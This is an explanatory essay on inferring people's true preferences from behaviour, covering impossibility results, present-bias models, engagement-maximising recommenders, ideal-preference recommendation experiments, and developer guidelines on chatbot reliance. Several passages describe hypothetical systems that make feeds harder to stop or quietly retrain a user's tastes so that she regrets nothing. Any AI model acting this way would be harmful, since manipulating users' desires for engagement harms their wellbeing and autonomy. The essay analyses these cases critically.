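"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour). We can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. More data wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The ambiguity also matters in practice. Whatever a system does without any knowledge of what someone wants, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function.

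Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Sam's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a plain description of what he does. Three absurd explanations are barely longer than that:

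- Sam wants nothing, and simply behaves as he does.
- At every moment, Sam wants to do exactly what he is doing, and he is perfectly rational.
- At every moment, Sam wants to do anything except what he is doing, and he always picks the worst option.

A sensible explanation would have to include much more, such as how strong each of Sam's biases is and when it affects him. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be longer than the absurd ones, though they argue for this and don't prove it. They do prove that we can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which Sam wants the opposite of everything he really wants and plans to get as little of it as possible. The mirror image needs only two extra minus signs. These results hold for any reasonable programming language, but someone could contrive a language in which the right explanation was the shortest.

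We reject the absurd explanations because we already assume that people mostly want things that are good for them and are moderately competent at getting them, so the result is not just a technicality. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. A weak assumption is enough to rule out the man who always picks the worst option, but choosing between the present-biased Sam and the one who is too strict takes a much stronger assumption, about which people reasonably disagree.

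They also point out that people often agree about what others want, so people must share some normative assumptions. An AI system could use these assumptions, but they seem to include people's own moral views, as the disagreement between liberals and conservatives about the preacher's true self showed. A system that adopted all of them would again have the labellers' biases.

Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want his money, or she may be in love with him and want him to win. Suppose she has strong cards but Bob is behaving very confidently. If Alice wants money and judges by her cards, she expects to win and matches the bet. If she wants Bob to win and judges by his behaviour, she expects to lose and also matches it. If Alice were a computer program,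 we could read the code and see which it was. With a human Alice, we would first have to make a further assumption about what the signals in her brain mean.

### Early attempts to infer the bias

If some assumption is unavoidable, researchers can at least choose a realistic one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) discusses people such as a daily smoker who wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model might predict this smoker's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values.

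One program infers people's preferences and present bias together. Its input is the route a simulated person takes through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each place gives some enjoyment on arrival and some afterwards, so a donut can be tempting but less satisfying overall. The program calculates how well different combinations of tastes, degrees of present bias and beliefs about which places are open would explain the route.

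A naive walker who prefers a cafe to a donut shop takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes the donut shop and goes in. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The detour is evidence that the desire for donuts is unwanted, because someone who was happy to eat them would have no reason to avoid the shop.

In one test, the walker ate donuts on two trips out of three and took the detour to the cafe on the other. Under a standard model, the best explanation would be that the walker preferred donuts and went to the cafe by mistake. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the cafe.

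The lean is small in both cases, and agreement with human judges is a weak test, since some of them may have favoured the vegetarian cafe because they approve of it. A detour can also have other causes. When participants didn't know how well informed the walker was, they commonly explained that the walker had set off for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Evans and his co-authors call their work a first step.

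Inferring desires from behaviour also depends on assuming the right bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program built to assume present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

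Shah and his co-authors tried to have a system learn the bias from data instead. They still needed assumptions because of the impossibility result. The first was that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The second was either that the person is close to rational or that the system already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. They tested this on simulated agents that had several kinds of bias and moved around a grid, and measured how much of the available reward someone could earn by relying on the system's conclusions.

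| What the system assumed | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The agent makes only random errors | 80% |
| The agent has an unknown bias but is close to rational | 86% |
| The agent has an unknown bias, and its goals in most tasks are known | 90% |
| The agent has an unknown bias, with no starting assumption of rationality | 3% |

Learning the bias therefore helped, but only when the system started with an assumption. The learned models also lost some reward because they relied on a neural network that planned imprecisely. For perfectly rational agents, an exact model of planning earned 98% of the reward, while the learned models earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, and they used no data from real people.

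These assumptions would be harder to defend for unwanted desires. We want to find out whether Sam's drinking is close to rational, so we can't start by assuming that it is. To know his goals in some tasks, someone would have to ask him. And people may not have the same bias across tasks, since the students in Danzer and Zeidler's canteen study showed no present bias about money that could predict their lunches.

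A known bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so an observer can't infer their preference from their route. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer. Similarly, Sam's attempts to avoid the pub may be better evidence of preferences than the behaviour of someone who was never tempted. But an observer can draw these conclusions only if they know about the optimism or the temptation.

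Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. This problem remains open, and Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey still lists it among the field's fundamental challenges.

### Browsing with two minds

The same problem affects online platforms on a much larger scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party at which a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. To separate this problem from greed, Kleinberg and his colleagues assume that the platform aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

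In their model, two systems share control of a browsing session. The impulsive one reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to stay. The reflective system also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and it takes into account that the impulsive system may prolong the visit. Four quantities describe the situation:

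- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead, per item.
- q, the *span*, is the chance after each item that the reflective system is still interested.
- p, the *moreishness*, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system, so that the user carries on automatically.

A session has two phases. In the first, the user still gets something out of the items. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W more than the alternative. In the second, the reflective system has had enough but the impulsive one keeps going. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. In total:

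items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1, and that a platform tries two changes to its original feed.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

Both changes double the time people spend, but one halves the value of the visit and the other doubles it. The platform can't tell which is which from session length.

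As the platform makes the feed harder to stop, time spent rises until p reaches 8/9, where the user views 12 items and gains nothing overall. A platform that maximised viewing time by adjusting only p would choose this point. If p rises any further, the user stops visiting altogether, which could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because more compelling items may also be better. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised v from 3 to 3.5, the user of the original feed would view 5 items and gain 9, slightly more than before. Time spent can also be a misleading measure when there is no temptation, for example when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed a single short video.

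Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several things a platform could observe to tell the cases apart:

- **Surveys.** Users of the second feed wanted to view 4 items and viewed 8, so they should report that half their time was unwanted. Users of the third should report none.
- **Visits.** If sessions get longer but fewer people come, the feed has probably become harder to stop and less worthwhile.
- **Breaks.** In the second feed, half of all viewing happens after the user has had enough. A pause gives these users a chance to leave, so many should do so. In the third feed, a pause should make little difference.
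- **Autoplay.** If starting the next video automatically increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.
- **Self-control tools.** If more users add break reminders as the platform increases viewing time, the extra time is probably unwanted.

The model is useful mainly for showing how these signals differ, and its numbers aren't estimates for any real platform. It assumes that users know how much a visit will be worth to them. The gym members foresaw only about a third of their present bias, which suggests that many users don't. Such users would keep visiting after the visits had stopped being worthwhile, so a platform that relied on visitor numbers would notice the problem too late. The model also assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the user's actual preferences, which would be the wrong way round for the strict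 Sam.

Knowing that users regret what they watch still wouldn't show what they want instead. *Recommended Selves* gives an example of two users who both think videos of type y are a waste of time. One would rather see type x, while the other thinks type x is a waste of time too and would rather see type z. If the platform has never shown them type z, nothing in their viewing could reveal the difference.

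### Users who try to teach the algorithm

People who know that a platform learns from their behaviour can act differently to influence it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-system model to this case. The user's reflective system decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive system determines how long the user stays.

Suppose that a tempting video holds a user for 10 minutes on average and a more rewarding one for 4. If she opens every video, the platform has no reason to show her the rewarding kind. To change that, she has to open the tempting kind so rarely that it brings the platform less time overall:

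share opened × 10 < 4.

The user must refuse more than 60% of the tempting videos and give up whatever enjoyment they would have brought her. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The others end up with the feed that suits the platform. If the user can instead press a button whose only benefit is to signal that she isn't interested, she doesn't need to look nearly as far ahead.

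This is a mathematical result about idealised users, but it matters for unwanted desires because present-biased people are the least likely to make a sacrifice now for a better feed later. The people who most need to correct the system may therefore be the least able to do so through their behaviour, and an easy way to object would help them most.

### What would break the tie

Sam's case suggests three kinds of extra evidence, and each needs an assumption of its own.

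| Evidence | What would suggest an unwanted desire | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | He pays to have the beer locked away | He understood the offer, and wants protection from temptation and not, say, peace with his wife |
| Behaviour after a break | He doesn't go back to drinking after a sober month | The month let him choose more freely, and didn't simply change what he likes |
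| Stated wishes | He says he would rather not want beer | He means it, and knows his own mind |

The gym contracts showed that people often accept commitments by mistake, so one locked cupboard is weak evidence of an unwanted desire. A break is hard to interpret because the same behaviour afterwards can have different causes. Sam may stay sober after his month off because the craving no longer controls him, or because his friends have stopped inviting him to the pub. The cause matters because *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests that when someone's preferences change, which ones should count depends on why they changed. If the person gave in to temptation, the earlier preferences seem the better guide, but if they fell ill or became a parent, the later ones do.

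The impossibility result also applies to stated wishes, because answering a question is a kind of behaviour and a sufficiently odd planner could explain any answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is much weaker than the assumption that Sam's evening choices are mistakes. Researchers can partly check it by asking him in private, in different words, and both before and after he has had a drink. A direct question is also the only one of the three that can distinguish a wish to drink less from a wish to stop wanting beer.

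Sam may be sincere and still not know. *How do you know you won't like it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models consumers who learn their preferences only through experience, and shows that a firm can slow or even stop this learning by choosing which products they try together. If Sam has had a beer with every dinner, football match and evening with friends since he was eighteen, he can't easily tell how much of his enjoyment came from the beer. A sober month would give him a comparison, so it would be worth asking him about his craving before and after it.

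## Systems that learn from what people say they would rather want

A drinker's purchases can't show whether he wishes he didn't want beer, but he can say so if asked. Recommender systems and chatbots could ask their users similar questions. So far, researchers have mostly built systems that ask people what they would ideally read or what they think good behaviour is, rather than which desires they would like to lose.

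### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually want to read with recommendations based on what they would ideally want to read. They first asked 898 people about 52 social media posts of news articles. People rated how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to, and said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later.

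The researchers used these answers to train models that predict a person's actual and ideal preferences for ten of the articles, using only the person's "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42. Because the models had learned from other people how these answers relate to ideals, they could estimate the ideals of a new user who had not been asked about them.

In the preregistered main experiment, 6,488 new people answered the questions about the 42 articles and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. The system picked it either at random, by predicted actual preference, or by predicted ideal preference. The most informative comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal models chose different articles. For example, the ideal model was more likely to pick personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to pick a paternity scandal.

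| | Based on actual preferences | Based on ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences are statistically significant, and 10 of the researchers' 11 predictions were correct. People enjoyed the ideal articles less but thought they had benefited more from reading them. A platform that kept whichever version got more clicks would have kept the one people valued less.

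The trade-off may be worse on a real platform. Everyone in the experiment had to read the recommended article, including the 60% of the ideal group who had said they would rather have a random one. Khambatta and colleagues found no sign that this affected the main results, but on a real platform those people would have scrolled past the article and gained nothing from it.

The "actual" recommendations were also not very tempting. In the training data, when the two models disagreed, the ideal model's article scored 15 points higher on people's ideal ratings and only 4 points lower on their actual ratings, both out of 100. A large platform with years of data could find articles that people have much more trouble resisting. Khambatta and colleagues expect better models to produce larger effects, but the loss of clicks could also be larger.

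It's also unclear how personal the ideals were. Recommending the article with the highest average ideal rating to everyone would have scored 65 out of 100, and tailoring the choice to each person raised this only to 68. For actual preferences, tailoring raised the score from 52 to 59. Much of what the ideal model learned may therefore have been what people in general think they ought to read. If so, some participants may have felt better off after reading finance tips because such tips are supposed to make people better off.

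One short session can't show whether that feeling lasts, whether anyone goes on to save more money, or whether people would keep using a service that recommended such articles every day. Participants said they would be slightly more likely to use it again and would pay 35 cents a month more, but nobody had to do either.

The experiment measures a mild form of endorsement, since people judged afterwards whether their time was well spent. But they were judging a few minutes of reading rather than the desire behind it. Someone who would ideally read about pensions may still be happy to have a taste for gossip, and the researchers didn't ask whether anyone wanted to lose it.

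### Whether people know what they will like

*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that replacing behaviour with stated preferences is not a solution, because people often can't explain their preferences. For example, they can tell that they prefer nachos to salad, but often not how they came to that view. The article recommends using statements alongside behaviour and other signals, such as search queries and how quickly people interact with a page.

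But people can be good at predicting preferences they can't explain. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. In 2023 and 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate particular films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, from 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later.

The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings. The correlation was 0.34 for the website's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for the recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding a member's guess to all the information available to the algorithms reduced the prediction error by 26%. The algorithms did about as well as people, or better, on old films that many members had rated. The trained recommenders were statistically indistinguishable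 from people at ranking one member's films, but the website's own predictions were clearly worse, with 56% of pairs in the right order compared with 72% for the members' guesses.

Only about 2% of the guesses led to a usable rating, and people mostly watch films they expect to like. Some members may also have given a film the rating they had predicted to be consistent. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 guesses about films that members said they hadn't seen but had in fact rated at least a month earlier. The correlation between these guesses and the ratings was 0.67, and the guesses can't have influenced the ratings.

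This study is about prediction, not endorsement. A man may correctly predict that he will give a violent film four stars and still wish he didn't enjoy violence. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask about such wishes, because it shows people know things about themselves that even a very large record of behaviour leaves out. However, a statement about what someone would rather want is harder to check than a guess about a film, which a later rating can prove wrong.

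Getting people to answer may be the bigger problem. Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, and only 3,200 of the 22,382 members who saw one ever gave a guess. A platform that relied on such questions would hear from only a minority of its users. Khambatta and colleagues' method could help, since a platform could ask a few thousand people about their ideals and estimate everyone else's. But the estimates would be least accurate for people whose ideals differ from the respondents'.

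### Learning one person's values through dialogue

A single rating gives people little chance to think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that first asks a person to reflect in conversation, then uses that conversation to judge an AI agent's behaviour as the person would.

In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker collect apples near other workers' plots and decided whether it was behaving respectfully. The system worked as follows:

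1. It picked a few varied examples of the worker's behaviour, and the person explained what was respectful or disrespectful about each.
2. A language model guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others they might consider.
3. The person said which of these mattered and why, and could revise their earlier answers.
4. The system asked about another example, chosen because it was especially unsure how the person would judge it.
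5. A language model read the whole conversation and judged new examples on the person's behalf.

The conversation took about 16 minutes. Each person then labelled 50 examples, which the researchers used to test the system. The system scored 68%, and a version without the reflective questions scored 59%. Guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone, and the two versions scored 65% and 53%.

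The gain is promising, but the studies were small and all the participants came from one university. Reflection also wasn't always the best method. People agreed with one another more about the car than about the farm, and for the car a simple neural network trained on 30 labels from each person reached 79%.

Participants' ideas of respect changed during the conversation, partly because of what the system suggested. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because people often form their preferences by thinking about them. But it also complicates the test, because people labelled the 50 examples after the conversation. If the system had persuaded someone that picking up litter was a sign of respect, it would then score well for predicting that they thought so. The version without reflective questions had no record of that part of the conversation, so some of the nine-point gain could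 come from predicting opinions that the system had helped to create. Asking people to label some examples before the conversation, and again a month later, would show how much their views had changed and whether they stood by their new views.

The participants judged how an agent should treat others, so the study doesn't measure whether they endorsed their own desires. The method could measure this with different questions. A system could ask Ruth which of her cravings she minds, suggest reasons she hadn't mentioned, and check a month later whether she still agreed with her answers.

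### Recommenders that ignore second-order desires

Brown complains that the signals recommenders rely on are ambiguous. Someone may spend twelve seconds on a video because they like it, because they hate it, or because their spouse started talking to them. This leads Brown to a stronger claim, that recommenders set people's first- and second-order desires against each other "by design".

This is a fair criticism of the signals that platforms use, but it isn't a reason to give up on recommenders. Khambatta and colleagues' system ranked articles much as an ordinary recommender does, differing only in what it tried to predict. Its developers first had to ask some people about their ideals, which supports Brown's view that a better recommender could hardly avoid asking users what they want.

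Brown's suggestions include more surveys, a choice of feeds run by outside organisations, and recommenders that users can talk to. Brown accepts that many people see no point in the controls that platforms already offer, but notes that this finding doesn't cover the more ambitious tools. Telling an assistant "less celebrity gossip, please" is easier than finding the right setting, but it wouldn't help people who don't think to complain.

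Giving people exactly what they ask for also has a drawback. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music about women who love women. If she had controlled her recommendations more tightly, she might never have seen them. The risk is greater for someone who is ashamed of a desire. A gay man who wished he were straight could ask such a system to hide everything about gay life, and it would remove the stories most likely to change his mind.

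Brown proposes that the system tell users what pattern it has noticed and ask whether they want more of the same. The explanation would have to be accurate. In one of Brown's examples, a progressive Muslim woman sees posts aimed at conservative Muslims and concludes that she is behaving like a conservative. She starts to avoid her relatives, even though the system may have chosen the posts only because of where she lives.

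### Judging a system by a person's final preferences

If a system can change what people want, its designers have to decide which of a person's preferences to judge it by. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on work by Micah Carroll and colleagues showing that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Systems that learn from demonstrations favour the preferences people had at the start, those that learn from people's ratings of their answers favour later judgements, and recommenders favour whatever holds attention now.

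Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy several constraints. One of these is their version of reflective endorsement. Let τ stand for the whole course of events, including how the person's preferences change, and let θ_T stand for the preferences they have at the end. The constraint is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back with their final preferences and consider what could easily have gone differently, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow.

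Suppose Nadia likes reading in the evening but is easily distracted by short videos. One app leaves her tastes as they are, and after a year she regrets the evenings she lost, so D is 3. Another gradually trains her to find books dull, and after a year she regrets nothing, so D is 0. If ε is 1, the constraint rules out the first app and allows the second. The constraint has the same flaw as relying on someone's approval of a drug after it has changed what they care about.

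Another constraint limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper commitments. This doesn't help Nadia, because the second app ends her conflict by removing her wish to read. A system could also satisfy the constraint by turning Frankfurt's unwilling addict into a willing one.

Kanwal and Tran rely on a separate constraint to prevent this kind of manipulation. It compares a person's preferences at each step with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention, and limits the total difference. Say that Nadia's desire to read would have stayed at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but falls by 0.1 a month for five months. The total difference is

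0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5.

If the limit is 1, the constraint rules out the second app, as it should.

But the same limit would prevent a system from helping Ruth. Suppose her craving would have stayed at 0.8, and a system she asked for help reduces it to 0.3 from the first month. The difference is 0.5 every month, so the total passes the limit in the third month. The system could stay within the limit only if her craving came back after two months. Because the differences add up over time, the constraint penalises a lasting change more than a temporary one, even when the person wanted the change to last.

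Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention isn't good enough for cases like addiction. They suggest the baseline should depend on the setting, so that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. For Ruth, the baseline could be the treatment a good doctor would give her. That would work, but whoever chose it would already have decided that Ruth is better off without her craving and that Nadia isn't better off without her love of books.

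Ruth asked for the change and Nadia didn't, which is the most obvious difference between them. A stricter rule could require a person to approve of the change both before and after it. It would allow Ruth's treatment and rule out Nadia's second app, but it would also rule out some good changes that people couldn't have wanted in advance. For example, the man who grew up among racists might have objected, before he moved away, to an offer to make him less suspicious of strangers.

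Carroll and colleagues considered an even more cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test and that little else may pass. The system could not be accused of manipulation, but it would often be useless.

### Who decides what counts as good reflection

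All these proposals depend on someone deciding which judgements should have authority. That person must also decide how much information reflective endorsement requires and when advice becomes pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that any answer already expresses a preference about preferences, which leads to a charge of circularity.

Suppose Elena, a surgeon, wonders whether she would like to be less ambitious. After a week at a silent retreat, she wants to lose the ambition. After a week of long conversations with colleagues and former patients, she wants to keep it. She was calm and well informed both times. To find out whether she endorses her ambition on reflection, we have to know which week was the better kind of reflection.

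We could ask Elena, but she might trust the retreat more when she is tired and the conversations more when she isn't, so we'd have to decide when to ask her. We could tell her to reflect on that question too, but then she would need a way of reflecting on it, alone or in company. At some point the designers have to choose a procedure that Elena's reflection hasn't justified.

A system doesn't have to decide which procedure is best when all reasonable ones give the same answer, as they may often do. Whether Ruth went on a silent retreat, spent a week with her friends or read every study of smoking ever published, she would probably still want to lose her craving. But someone has to decide which procedures are reasonable, and every procedure available in 1950 might have led a gay man to the same unhappy conclusion, that he wanted to be rid of his attraction to men.

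It also helps to separate obvious faults from rival ideals. Someone who refuses a medicine because they have confused it with another will normally call the refusal a mistake once they find out. People of very different outlooks agree that false information, drunkenness and threats make a judgement worse, so designers can correct for these without a complete theory of good reflection. But Elena was sober, well informed and under no threat in both weeks, so these corrections don't settle her case.

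A third option is to let people choose how they reflect, which at least avoids imposing the designers' ideal on them. But a man whose family taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to men may choose to think it over with his family.

The objection therefore gives good reason to doubt that a neutral procedure could discover what each person would endorse. It doesn't show that all procedures are equally good, just as disagreement among doctors doesn't show that all treatments are. A sensible system would try more than one kind of reflection and become less certain if the results disagreed. If Elena gives two different answers, the system shouldn't try to change her ambition in either direction unless she asks, and what it does for her should be easy to undo.

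### Alternatives to preferences

In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy people's preferences. They say that a ranking of options leaves out much of what people value and why, and that some values can't be placed on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

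This approach can handle unwanted desires without a theory of each person's ideal self. A good librarian, for example, finds the book a reader asks for, doesn't press thrillers on someone who has said he is trying to read fewer of them, and doesn't lecture him if he borrows one anyway. An AI assistant that behaved like this would avoid many of the problems of final preferences.

But professional standards can be wrong in the same way as individual wishes. For decades, psychiatrists who tried to make gay patients straight were following their profession's standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that people can argue about a public standard and change it, as American psychiatrists did in 1973, while the preferences a system infers are hard to inspect. That seems right, but the data are still necessary, because the librarian can't respect the reader's wish for fewer thrillers until she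 knows about it.

"Full-Stack Alignment" (2025), by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and others, extends the argument to institutions. An AI system that does exactly what its owner intends can still harm people if the owner's goals conflict with theirs, as when a company earns more the longer its users scroll. Edelman and his colleagues want both AI systems and institutions to use "thick" models of value, which would represent people's values in enough detail to tell lasting values from passing wants.

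Kanwal and Tran object that this proposal mostly describes a good arrangement, without giving a mechanism for training a system to produce one. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own framework, which leaves open how to measure dissatisfaction, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use. A more specific difficulty is that how long a want has lasted is a poor guide to whether someone endorses it. Ruth may have craved cigarettes for thirty years but wanted to be rid of the craving only since last week.

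### What AI developers say about reliance

Companies that build chatbots have to settle such questions in practice, at least roughly. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a long statement of how it wants them to behave. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), applies reflective endorsement to the use of chatbots: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". It says Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance "if this isn't in the person's genuine interest", and should hold people's attention only in the way "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" would.

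Their example is someone who asks Claude for a piece of code. Relying on Claude is fine if the person has no interest in learning to write it, but it is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. Two users can therefore send the same request and need different help because of what they have said about themselves. A recommender based only on clicks would miss this information.

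The rule is harder to apply when someone's wishes conflict over time. Suppose a student says on Monday that she wants to learn to program, then on Thursday night, an hour before a deadline, asks for the finished answer. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to consider both her immediate request and her deeper goals, and to respect her right to make decisions about her own life while caring about her long-term flourishing. They give no formula for combining these. Claude could reasonably mention what she said on Monday, ask which she wants now, and accept her answer.

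The rule also requires Claude to predict what someone would endorse on reflection, which means choosing the right kind of reflection. Askell and colleagues want Claude to serve people's long-term well-being "without being overly paternalistic or imposing its own notion of what is good". For guidance, they point to what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, for example that flattery and encouraging isolation are harmful and that moralising is disrespectful. This approach is closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standards for a role than to a calculation of each user's ideal preferences. It gives clear advice about a chatbot that flatters lonely people to keep them talking, but much less about a user who wants help to suppress an attraction he believes is sinful. Refusing could be paternalistic, and agreeing could strengthen a wish that other people's contempt produced.

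OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. In October 2025, it added a section on users' ties to the wider world, which discourages ChatGPT from behavior that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on it. A rule about one known danger is easier to check than a general test of what people would endorse, but it covers fewer cases. For instance, it wouldn't help the student whose reliance on finished answers isn't emotional.

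Both documents show what the companies intend, but not how their chatbots behave. Anthropic acknowledges in the preface to the online version of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. A developer could test the rule about reliance by adapting the digital addiction experiment. It could ask regular users how much they would like to use the chatbot and for what, give a random half a tool to limit their use, and ask everyone again some weeks later. If many people set strict limits on late-night conversations but none on help with code, the developer would know which kind of reliance to look at first. It should also ask them whether they want to be rid of the desire for those conversations or only want more sleep.
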